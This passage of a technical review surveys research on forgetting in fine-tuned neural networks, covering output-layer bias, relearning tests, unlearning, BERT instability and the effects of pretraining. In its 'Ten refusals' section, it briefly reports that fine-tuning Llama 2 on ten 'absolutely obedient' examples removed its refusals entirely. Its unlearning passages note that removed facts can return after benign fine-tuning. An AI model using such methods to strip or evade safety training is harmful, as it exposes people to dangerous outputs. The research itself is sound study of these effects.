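A third test discards the model's output layer and measures how useful the features beneath it still are. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's image network on ten datasets, one at a time. After each run, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of several other datasets. They did the same with the original CLIP and compared the scores.

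Training a new classifier on the image features is a more reliable test here than CLIP's usual comparison of images with phrases. Fine-tuning only the image half of CLIP can leave it misaligned with the text half, and the comparison then fails even if the image features still separate cats from dogs well. A new classifier can adjust to the changed features.

Even with newly trained classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on the other datasets in all ten cases. The drop was 11.1 percentage points after training on photographs of house numbers, 5.7 after satellite images and 1.0 after CIFAR-100, a varied set of small pictures. So part of the damage was in the features, and correcting the output scores could not repair it. Consistent with this, penalizing changes to the features reduced the drop after training on house numbers from 11.1 points to 0.7 and barely changed accuracy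 on the house numbers themselves.

A high score on this test does not mean the fine-tuned model could have done the task unaided, because the new classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples. A low score does not prove that the information was erased either, since it may survive in a form a linear classifier can't use.

Mai and colleagues also examined features, using a method that assigns each image to the class whose average features are nearest, and found that fine-tuning usually improved them for the left-out classes. Their results probably differ from those of Mukhoti and colleagues because their training and test data were more alike. Training on sketches of some objects helps a network with sketches of others, but training on house numbers helps little with satellite images. Consistent with this, Mai and colleagues saw smaller gains when they trained on animals and tested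 on everything else. Mixing a few old examples into the training data, known as replay, may also be enough to protect the features. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that the features of pretrained image models lost almost nothing with minimal replay, while protecting the output layer took far more.

### The detector that kept its head

If much of the damage is in the output layer, keeping the original one should help. Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, report an extreme case. They fine-tuned YOLOv8n, a small network that finds objects in photographs, to detect six kinds of fruit, and kept its original output layers, or "head", for the 80 everyday categories in the COCO dataset. They trained only a new fruit head in one run, and also trained some of the layers below it in two others. The deepest run raised the fruit score from 0.675 to 0.773 on a scale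 from 0 to 1. The COCO score was 0.367 in all three runs.

A saved head prevents two kinds of loss. A detector with six fruit outputs can't report a bicycle, whatever its features contain, so replacing the head removes the old ability at once, and restoring the old head reverses that loss. The old head also never trains on fruit, so its scores can't acquire the bias that Mai and colleagues found. But the old head can't adjust to changes in the features, so if it works as well as before, the features it uses can't have changed in any way that affects its accuracy.

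That makes the identical scores surprising. In two of the runs, training had altered layers that normally feed the COCO head, which would usually change at least a few detections. Gandhi and Gandhi say that they "conceptually combined" the two detectors and that unmodified parts of the network represented the original one. If the COCO head had its own unmodified path through the network, its score would have stayed at 0.367 however much fine-tuning damaged the other layers. Gandhi and Gandhi also say that the head relies on the potentially modified layers, and they checked that the combined model contained the altered weights, but they don't show that the COCO predictions passed through those weights. Comparing individual detections from the three runs would help show whether they did, since identical boxes would mean that the altered layers had played no part.

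The experiment also froze the first ten layers throughout, and its baseline was the run with only a new head, not the original detector. At most, it shows that moderate changes to the later layers don't necessarily hurt a head that is left unchanged during training. Language models normally lack this protection because they use the same output layer for every task.

When Mai and colleagues froze the old output layer but still used it during fine-tuning, the features got worse. On Office-Home, accuracy using only the features on classes left out of fine-tuning was 73.7 per cent for the base model, 75.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5 with the frozen layer. They suggest that training has to favour the trained classes, and that it distorts the features if it can't lower the other classes' scores in the output layer.

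### Half of the old questions

Brief retraining supplies much more information, so the design of the test matters more. Zheng and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on statements giving details such as the birthdays and employers of 100,000 fictitious people, and then on questions and answers about the same people. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its score on the old questions collapsed.

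For the recovery test, the researchers retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and scored it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent when they started from a checkpoint in the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96 per cent when they started from the end of that task. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the retraining could not have supplied the missing answers, and the facts must have survived in the model.

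In the paper's terms, the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to that kind of question. But that ability may itself have been erased and then relearned, since half of the old questions gave the model a lot of practice at answering questions about fictitious people. The experiment therefore shows that the facts survived, but not whether the skill of retrieving them did.

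Training on other material sometimes restores a lost ability. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on eight unrelated tasks in turn, its score on an earlier task occasionally fell to zero and then recovered during training on later tasks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a similar effect in models whose developers had deliberately removed certain facts. The facts came back after fine-tuning on sentences that had the same form but were about different people or things.

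### A model that never knew

Many experiments retrain a model on what it has forgotten and take fast relearning as a sign that the knowledge was still there. But a pretrained network learns most things quickly, and its general features may be enough to explain the speed, even if no trace of the particular ability remains. The model's relearning speed should therefore be compared with the learning speed of a model that never had the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible. Hetherington and Seidenberg made a simple version of this comparison in 1989 and found that their network relearned old sums faster than it learned new ones.

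*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a much stricter control for single facts. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of invented facts, such as "the element of Myrorak is zoridium". A control version was trained on the words "Myrorak" and "zoridium" just as often, but never in the same fact. A third version learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, and after 100 steps Zhou began teaching them the true fact.

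The version previously trained on the fact learned it faster than the control in all three repetitions of the experiment. The version trained on the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so the difference seems to come from a surviving trace of the fact itself, not from practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element.

The advantage was small, however. A separate set of facts that the model had never seen took just under four training updates to learn, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or about 18 per cent. Without this control, an observer who saw a forgotten fact return within a few updates might have concluded that it had survived almost intact, even though a new fact would have taken hardly any longer.

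The forgetting was also incomplete. When relearning began, the first version still gave the right answer somewhat more probability than the control did. Zhou adjusted for this statistically, and its advantage in relearning remained. He also tried to force a deeper loss, but this brought the versions close together only when it ruined the whole model. The experiment therefore shows savings after partial forgetting in one fairly small model, but not how much survives when the old answer is completely gone.

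Researchers who study "unlearning", the deliberate removal of something from a model, can compare their results with a model trained from scratch without the relevant data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten such models for an image-classification task and compared them with models from which various methods had removed one class. Several methods reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but the resulting models still differed internally from models that had never seen it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, a model trained from scratch scored 0.80 against the others, while one of the apparently successful methods scored 0.52. These differences also made the class easier to restore by retraining.

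Comparison with a control can also count against hidden knowledge. *UNO* (2025) reports retraining image generators for 50 steps after they had unlearned one kind of picture. Every unlearned model regained more of the removed content than the control did when the pictures were photographs of faces, but less when they were handwritten digits. Without the control, any return of the removed digit would have looked like hidden knowledge. Unlearning methods act directly against the content they are meant to remove, so these results don't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, but studies of fine-tuning need a control too.

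### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues avoided the problem by finding a case where old facts come back without any retraining on them. They trained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 fictitious people. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the list of cities, into two halves and gave each group answers from only one half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

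Recall of the first group's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. As training on the new people continued, much of that recall came back, and after that it slowly declined. The first group never reappeared in the training data, so the knowledge must have survived the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly, without a collapse or recovery.

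To separate the two processes, they split the change in the model's output scores. If z(t) stands for the scores on one old fact after t steps of fine-tuning, then

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t),

where c(t) is the average change over all the first group's facts of the same type, such as home towns, and v(t) is whatever remains for this particular fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. The collapse was therefore a shared push towards the answers in the new data, much like the bias that Mai and colleagues corrected with one constant. The slow decline was damage to individual facts.

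A simplified model explains why the push is shared. Questions of the same type have similar internal representations. If α measures this similarity, a training step on the new facts moves the internal state of every old fact by roughly −α times the average error signal from the new ones. Because this shift is the same for every old fact, their positions relative to one another don't change. The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard operation that holds the size of the internal state fixed, so that a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model starts to learn the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reduces it.

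The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts it already knew while they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then gradually declined. When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, recall of the old facts kept declining and never recovered. But most of the old facts returned when the researchers removed the single strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit used no information about the old facts, so fine-tuning had hidden most of them without erasing them.

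The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on the new facts, the edited one still recalled more of the old ones. Both accounts are therefore partly right, and a single run can quickly make some knowledge inaccessible and slowly erase it. It is unclear how far this extends beyond isolated facts, because a skill such as arithmetic may not have a separate set of answers that one shared shift can hide.

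### Ten refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but even harmless fine-tuning can make it refuse less often, as happened with Ren and colleagues' models trained on maths problems and with Kalajdzievski's Llama 2. Counting refusals before and after fine-tuning can't show whether the ability to refuse was erased or is only out of reach, because the model would give the same answers in either case.

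Zheng and colleagues did test recovery, though after fine-tuning on less benign data. They trained a Llama 2 chat model for ten epochs on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, fell from 100 per cent to 0. They then trained the damaged model for another ten epochs on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model. The score rose to about 99 per cent.

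They take this as a sign that the safety training had survived. It may have, but refusing is easy to learn, and a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score. The experiment lacks a control in which a Llama 2 model that never had safety training learns the same ten refusals and is tested on harmless requests as well. If that model also reached 99 per cent, the recovery would not be evidence that the original training had survived.

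## Can the cause be neither?

A model can perform poorly after fine-tuning because the training itself went wrong. The best-documented case is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning it sometimes failed completely. Experiments in 2020 ruled out the two causes that researchers had first proposed, forgetting and a shortage of data.

### Same recipe, different seed

In pretraining, BERT learns to predict words in a text that are hidden from it. To turn it into a classifier, developers replace its output layer with a new one that has random weights, then fine-tune the whole network. A random seed sets those new weights and the order of the training examples. With the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers and 340 million weights, changing only the seed could determine whether fine-tuning produced a good classifier or one no better than always choosing the most common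 answer. Most failures occurred on datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, so small datasets became the usual explanation.

In *Mixout*, Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) suspected that forgetting also played a part. At each training step, their method picks neurons at random and temporarily resets those neurons' outgoing weights to their pretrained values. They showed that, for a simplified kind of loss function, this acts like a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty's strength is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking a neuron.

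Mixout made fine-tuning more reliable. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, 7 of 20 ordinary runs failed, but only one did with Mixout at p = 0.7. The average score rose from 38.8 to 57.4, while the best score fell from 63.3 to 62.1, so Mixout mainly improved the bad runs. The evidence that it did so by preventing forgetting was thin, and came from a small network trained on one set of handwritten digits and then on another. That network forgot less with Mixout than with dropout, a standard method that randomly disables neurons during training, but even with Mixout its accuracy on the old digits fell from 99.2 to about 72 per cent.

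### Putting the old layers back

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, looked for forgetting in BERT. They fine-tuned it on RTE, a set of about 2,500 sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. For three failed runs and three successful ones, they measured how well the model could still predict hidden words in Wikipedia articles, which were part of BERT's pretraining data. Then they put the pretrained weights back, one layer at a time from the top, and repeated the measurement.

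The failed models had become much worse at predicting hidden words, so forgetting did accompany failure. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers often brought the ability back. The successful models had also forgotten in their upper layers, but far less.

This doesn't show whether the forgetting caused the failure or the reverse. But in the failed runs, the training loss stayed close to 0.69 (ln 2), the loss from giving two answers equal probability. These models had not learned their training examples, which rules out overfitting. They also had not gained a new ability in exchange for the old ones they lost. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that optimisation, the process of adjusting the weights to lower the training loss, had broken down and damaged the upper layers.

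*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that makes it unlikely that early damage stopped the model from learning. Up to six of the top layers started from random values instead of their pretrained weights. If losing what the upper layers had learned were enough to ruin a run, accuracy should have fallen, but average accuracy on RTE rose from 69.5 to 72.6 per cent. Resetting more layers eventually hurt performance, so the lower layers contain something the task needs.

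### A thousand examples

To test the other explanation, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds on 1,000-example subsets of CoLA, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question).

Many runs failed when the researchers trained on 1,000 examples for the usual three epochs. At 16 examples per step, that is only about 190 steps, compared with nearly 20,000 for three epochs of the full QNLI dataset. When they kept the 1,000 examples but trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one failed on CoLA. Held-out scores were still lower than with the full data, as expected with a smaller sample.

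Their results on SciTail, a dataset built from science questions, show how large each effect is. BERT averaged 95.1 per cent after three epochs on the full training set of about 23,600 examples. With 1,000 examples and three epochs, it averaged 69.8. With the same 1,000 examples and 71 epochs, about as many steps as the full run, it averaged 87.5. So nearly 18 points of the 25-point drop came from stopping too soon, and less than 8 from having fewer examples. A developer who mistook the low score for overfitting would probably have cut the training even shorter.

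### Steps that were too large

The training software uses the gradient to set the direction and size of each weight's change. In the failed run that Mosbach and colleagues plot, the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, and only the top layers had sizeable ones. The top layers therefore kept changing while the rest of the network hardly changed, which explains why the forgetting was concentrated in the top layers. In the successful run the gradients were also small at first, but they began to grow after about 70 steps and ended up nearly a hundred times as large as in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, showed the same pattern.

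Part of the trouble was a missing correction in the training software. BERT's developers used a version of Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's steps using two running averages. If g is the gradient for one weight at step t, the averages are

m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g and v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g².

Adam then moves the weight by the learning rate times m_t/√v_t, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so both are too small early on, but not by the same proportion. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m is a tenth of the gradient after one step and √v is about 0.032 of its size. The weight therefore moves 3.2 times as far as it should. Standard Adam fixes this with a "bias correction", which multiplies the learning rate by

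√(1 − β₂^t) / (1 − β₁^t).

BERT's developers left the correction out, and popular software libraries copied them.

| Step | Correction factor | Uncorrected step, as a multiple of the corrected one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The recipe did include a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first tenth of training. But a run on RTE lasts only about 470 steps, so the warm-up ends at step 47, when the uncorrected updates are still 4.6 times as large as the corrected ones. On QNLI the warm-up takes almost 2,000 steps, and by the end of it the uncorrected updates are only 8 per cent larger. This helps explain why failures were so common on small datasets, where training ended before the missing correction stopped mattering.

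Zhang and colleagues found the same fault independently. Without the correction, 24 of their 50 runs on RTE scored below 55 per cent, close to guessing. They describe these models as underfitting because the training loss was also worse. When they retested earlier remedies with the correction, most of the benefit disappeared. On MRPC, for example, the average was 90.4 with Mixout and 90.8 without it. Mixout had probably been compensating for the oversized steps by pulling the model back towards weights from which it could still learn.

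The correction isn't essential in itself. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, pretrained a language model with 160 million weights and got equally good results with and without it, provided the learning rate was well chosen and was warmed up and then decayed. They argue that the correction is just a hidden learning-rate schedule. With β₁ and β₂ both at 0.95, it even makes early steps larger, multiplying the first by about 4.5. They didn't test fine-tuning, but their account fits the BERT results, where training for longer at a lower learning rate also prevented most failures.

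### Twenty epochs

Mosbach and colleagues recommended restoring the correction and training for 20 epochs instead of three, with the same peak learning rate of 0.00002. The table gives the average held-out score and the standard deviation across seeds. RTE scores are percentages of correct answers. The other two columns use different measures, each with a maximum of 100. On CoLA, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

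| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Correction and 20 epochs | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The new recipe mostly removed bad runs and did little for the best ones. On RTE, the best Mixout run scored 74.4, against 71.1 for the best run with the new recipe. The table is slightly unfair to Mixout, because the Mixout figures match a single setting from the paper by Lee and colleagues. Another setting in that paper averaged 58.3 on CoLA, still below the new recipe's 62.1.

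Forgetting and small datasets were both associated with failure, but neither caused it. Forgetting was a by-product of failed optimisation. Small datasets were associated with failure because developers set the length of training in epochs, so a smaller dataset meant a shorter run.

Some variation between seeds remained once training no longer failed. On RTE, models with almost the same training loss still differed noticeably in held-out accuracy, which Mosbach and colleagues attribute to differences in generalisation. Part of this variation may be chance, since a standard deviation of 2.7 points corresponds to only seven or eight of the 278 held-out examples. Held-out accuracy showed no sign of harmful overfitting, even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001, although the researchers did not track held-out loss here.

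### Recent failures in larger models

A learning rate that is too high can still ruin a run. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports LoRA runs at a learning rate of 0.003, three times the best value. In 16 configurations, a Llama model with 8 billion weights ended with a held-out loss no better than the base model's. Qwen3-8B runs that held this learning rate constant ended 1.7 to 5.0 above their lowest held-out loss. Overfitting can also make loss fall and then rise, but it is a less likely cause here because each run passed through its 5,000 examples only once. Letting the learning rate decay lowered the final loss by an average of 2.03.

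Rounding errors can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a small reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Training should have brought its accuracy on these problems close to 100 per cent. Instead, accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one software package and 84 per cent in another, and then fell. Overfitting can't explain a falling score on the training problems. The fall could be mistaken for forgetting, because the model was losing answers it had been able to produce.

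Qi and colleagues traced the collapse to a number format. Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to generate answers and another to compute the weight changes. The two should assign the same probability to every token, but they round differently, and the discrepancies build up over a long answer. The common BF16 format is less precise than the older FP16 format. The next number above 1 is about 1.008 in BF16, compared with about 1.001 in FP16. When the researchers switched both programs to FP16, accuracy on the training problems reached about 99 per cent. Keeping BF16 for the weight changes but generating answers in a much more precise format also prevented the collapse, though it made generation nearly three times slower. The starting model scored about the same on maths benchmarks in either format, so the rounding was damaging the training rather than the answers directly. The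 mismatch between the two programs grew before the runs collapsed, which gives developers a possible warning sign.

New tokens can also destabilise training. Developers often add special tokens to mark the parts of a conversation, and each one needs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding such tokens with random embeddings to two language models. The smaller model trained normally, but in the larger one the gradients spiked and some of its specialised sub-networks stopped working. The developers fixed this by initially setting each new embedding to the average of the embeddings for the word fragments in the token's name. They then trained for 100 steps with most of the network frozen so that the new embeddings could adapt first.

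Faulty data can leave the training curves and benchmark scores looking normal. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes fine-tuning SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, partly on conversations in which an opening instruction, the system message, assigns the model a character. Benchmark scores looked fine, but the model ignored requests to talk like a pirate. A bug had removed the custom system message from every training example. The model was trained on replies in the voice of a vampire, for example, under a default message describing a helpful assistant, and it tended to change character at random mid-conversation. Held-out examples prepared with the same code would have had the same fault, so the held-out loss could not have exposed it. The developers found the bug by chatting with the model and then reading the formatted training data, and fixing it did not change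 the benchmark scores.

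## Why do models that learn the new task equally well forget different amounts?

Joshi and colleagues found two training settings that produced models within about a point of each other on a tool-use task but more than nine points apart on old abilities. How well the models learned the new task can't explain that gap. Many different sets of weights fit the same target data, and the target score doesn't measure how they differ on other tasks. The gap could come from the size of the training steps, the base model, or which of these sets of weights training happened to find.

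Two models that learn the new task "equally well" by training loss may still differ in held-out loss, so the one that forgot more might also do better on new examples of the task. Matching runs on held-out loss or a held-out score is a stricter comparison.

### Smaller steps

Rofin and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same training loss and found that models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and common sense. They had fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations, using a different constant learning rate for each run.

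Some of the drop below the base models' scores may come from the prompt format, because the base models got plain questions and the fine-tuned models got questions with chat markers around them. This doesn't affect the comparison between learning rates, since all the fine-tuned models got the markers.

They also measured how far fine-tuning had rotated each model's internal representations. At any layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The points spread out more in some directions than in others. Rofin and colleagues found the k directions of greatest spread in the base model and in the fine-tuned model, then averaged the angles between the two sets:

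mean principal angle = (1/k) · Σ arccos(σᵢ).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the product of the two matrices of directions, and each is the cosine of one angle. The measure is zero for identical models, and if k is 1, it is the angle between two lines. At the same training loss, higher learning rates rotated the representations further.

To explain this, the researchers moved the weights gradually from their position before a single training step to their position after it, recording the loss and the angle of rotation along the way. The loss fell quickly, then levelled off, while the angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Doubling the length of a step therefore roughly doubles the angle but less than doubles the improvement in loss.

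A simple formula shows the consequence. Suppose a step of length a lowers the loss by ga − ha²/2 and rotates the representations by ca, where h is the curvature of the loss. The rotation per unit of improvement is

c / (g − ha/2),

which rises with a. If g, h and c are all 1, a step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. For the same total improvement, the longer steps produce 1.8 times as much rotation. Increasing the curvature h has the same effect as lengthening the step.

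This argument assumes that rotations from successive steps add up rather than cancel. Rofin and colleagues examined only the first 100 steps this way, although most of the difference between learning rates arose early. The argument also explains only the rotation, not the lost answers. Models with more rotation forgot more, but the experiment doesn't show that the rotation caused the forgetting.

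Lower rates can also limit what a model learns. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 5,000 invented news passages. At the learning rate that gave the best results on questions about the news, the model's score on those questions rose from 15.5 to 40.9 per cent, while its maths score fell from 49.9 to 24.5. A lower rate preserved a maths score of 45.2, but the news score reached only 36.3. So a lower rate is clearly better only when both rates can reach the score required on the new task.

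### Longer pretraining

The amount of forgetting also depends on the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, which tests replies to users, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC. Its performance was similar to that of checkpoints pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

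In that experiment, the longer-pretrained model also did worse on the target task. A second experiment comes closer to showing equal learning with unequal forgetting. When the researchers trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the target score, but the longer-pretrained models' scores fell more on several text benchmarks.

These checkpoints all came from one pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in length of training. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they fine-tuned these models at a fixed learning rate, loss on web text rose more in those with more pretraining. Adding random noise to the weights also raised the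 loss more in those models, so they had become more sensitive to weight changes in general, not just to fine-tuning.

Choosing the best learning rate for fine-tuning each model sometimes removed the problem. Even with this tuning, extra pretraining eventually raised the 30-million-weight models' web-text loss after fine-tuning on four of the six target datasets, including maths and code.

The paper also offers a mathematical model in which a simple two-layer network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But it also gives noise something new to damage. If the weight matrices have d rows and columns, and the noise has variance γ², learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by

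2dγ²σ − σ² = σ(2dγ² − σ).

Learning strong features improves the network despite the noise. Once σ falls below 2dγ², learning each further feature makes the noisy network worse, even though the network without noise is still improving.

Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in models with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still overtrain when trained on more data, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per weight at that size, whereas overtraining in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500 per weight.

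### Narrow valleys

Sharpness may explain this fragility. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current position. A well-pretrained model sits near the bottom of a valley in the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, then

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in that direction. For the same distance, a model in a valley with twice the curvature forgets twice as much.

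Rofin and colleagues trace the sharpness to learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. In the simplest case, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of a valley by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the valley's curvature. If λ exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time and training leaves the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of narrow valleys, and lowering it lets the model settle into them. Language models are trained with noisier, more complicated algorithms, so 2/η is only a rough limit on the curvature.

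The researchers estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Two open models, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, were pretrained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of training and decayed at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose rapidly as it decayed. Forgetting in fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints increased suddenly at the same point.

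A direct test did not confirm this. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second run, but it changed similarly in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of dataset interfered, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

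Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all the small models they trained, but the models with more pretraining were still more fragile. Decay to a low rate therefore can't fully explain the difference, although the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

Deliberately changing the pretraining gives better evidence. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with an algorithm that favours flat valleys. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. They fine-tuned these models and conventionally pretrained ones on five datasets, and compared forgetting at the same held-out loss on the target data. In 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, the pretraining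 loss rose by 0.1 with the flat-valley algorithm and by 0.5 with the usual one. The advantage remained when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so the flatter models weren't forgetting less just because they had learned less.

Watts and colleagues also varied the learning rate in pretraining, which supplies some of the evidence missing from the SmolLM3 test. With the amount of pretraining data fixed, a higher peak rate and a shorter decay both reduced forgetting. Forgetting was lowest when the rate decayed over the last 5 per cent of training, the shortest decay they tried, but a 20 per cent decay gave the base model with the lowest loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between base-model quality and fine-tuned performance in models with about a billion weights, where stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each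 step, gave better scores after fine-tuning.

At a larger scale, Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B on another 50 billion tokens with each algorithm. The flat-valley version then forgot 22 to 35 per cent less when fine-tuned on three of four datasets, but no less on the fourth, a collection of music data. The researchers don't know why the music data was an exception.

They also compared the curvature formula's predictions with fine-tuning runs of the 60-million-weight models. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower in the flatter models, but the formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred. Its errors grew with longer pretraining and higher learning rates during fine-tuning, so it was least accurate in the conditions that cause the most forgetting.

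### Any even digit will do

A task often has many correct solutions, and some are closer to the base model than others. *RL's Razor* proposes that this distance determines how much a model forgets. In its experiments, Qwen models with 3 billion weights learned maths, science questions or tool use through either SFT or RL. When scores on the new task were similar, the RL models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

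The paper measures distance by the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on prompts x from the new task:

E_x [ Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ].

The sum is over possible answers y. The measure is large when the fine-tuned model gives low probability to answers that had high probability under the base model.

On text that the base model generates, this divergence equals the rise in loss, as with the measure of old abilities described earlier. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves the same equality for an old task that the original model's predictions fit perfectly. No such equality applies to KL divergence on the new task, so its relationship to forgetting has to be established by experiment.

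The clearest experiment used a small network trained on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. For a picture of a digit, the network only had to answer with a digit of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 6. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and tested how well it still recognised clothing. One SFT run labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any digit of the correct parity.

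Such solutions can be far apart. For example, suppose that for an even digit, the base network gives each of the five even answers a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02.

| New behaviour for even digits | Correct answers | KL divergence from the base network |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 100% | 1.02 |
| Any even digit, equally often | 100% | 0.11 |

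The table uses KL(π‖π₀) because the reverse, KL(π₀‖π), is infinite when the new model gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability under the base model.

In the experiment, the SFT and RL results fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, and that curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. No other measure explained as much. Changes in the weights explained 34 to 58 per cent, and changes in internal activations, which are closer to what Rofin and colleagues measured, explained 52 to 55 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

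The researchers also tested the idea by computing the correct labels closest to the base network's own predictions and using them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities well if its target answers are close to what the model would already output.

RL tends towards nearby solutions because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model with answer distribution p produces many answers and we keep only those in S, the set of correct ones. For any distribution q that always gives correct answers,

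KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expression is smallest when q equals p(·|S), the distribution of the answers we kept. Filtering a model's own answers therefore gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's original one. The paper proves that repeating this process leads to the correct solution nearest the base model, under conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet. The proof concerns KL(π‖π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π). In the digit experiment, however, KL(π‖π₀) explained nearly as much, 93 per cent.

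SFT answers written by a person or another model may be correct but very different from what the base model would usually write. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of classification, that learning an arbitrary preference among correct answers can disturb predictions on earlier tasks.

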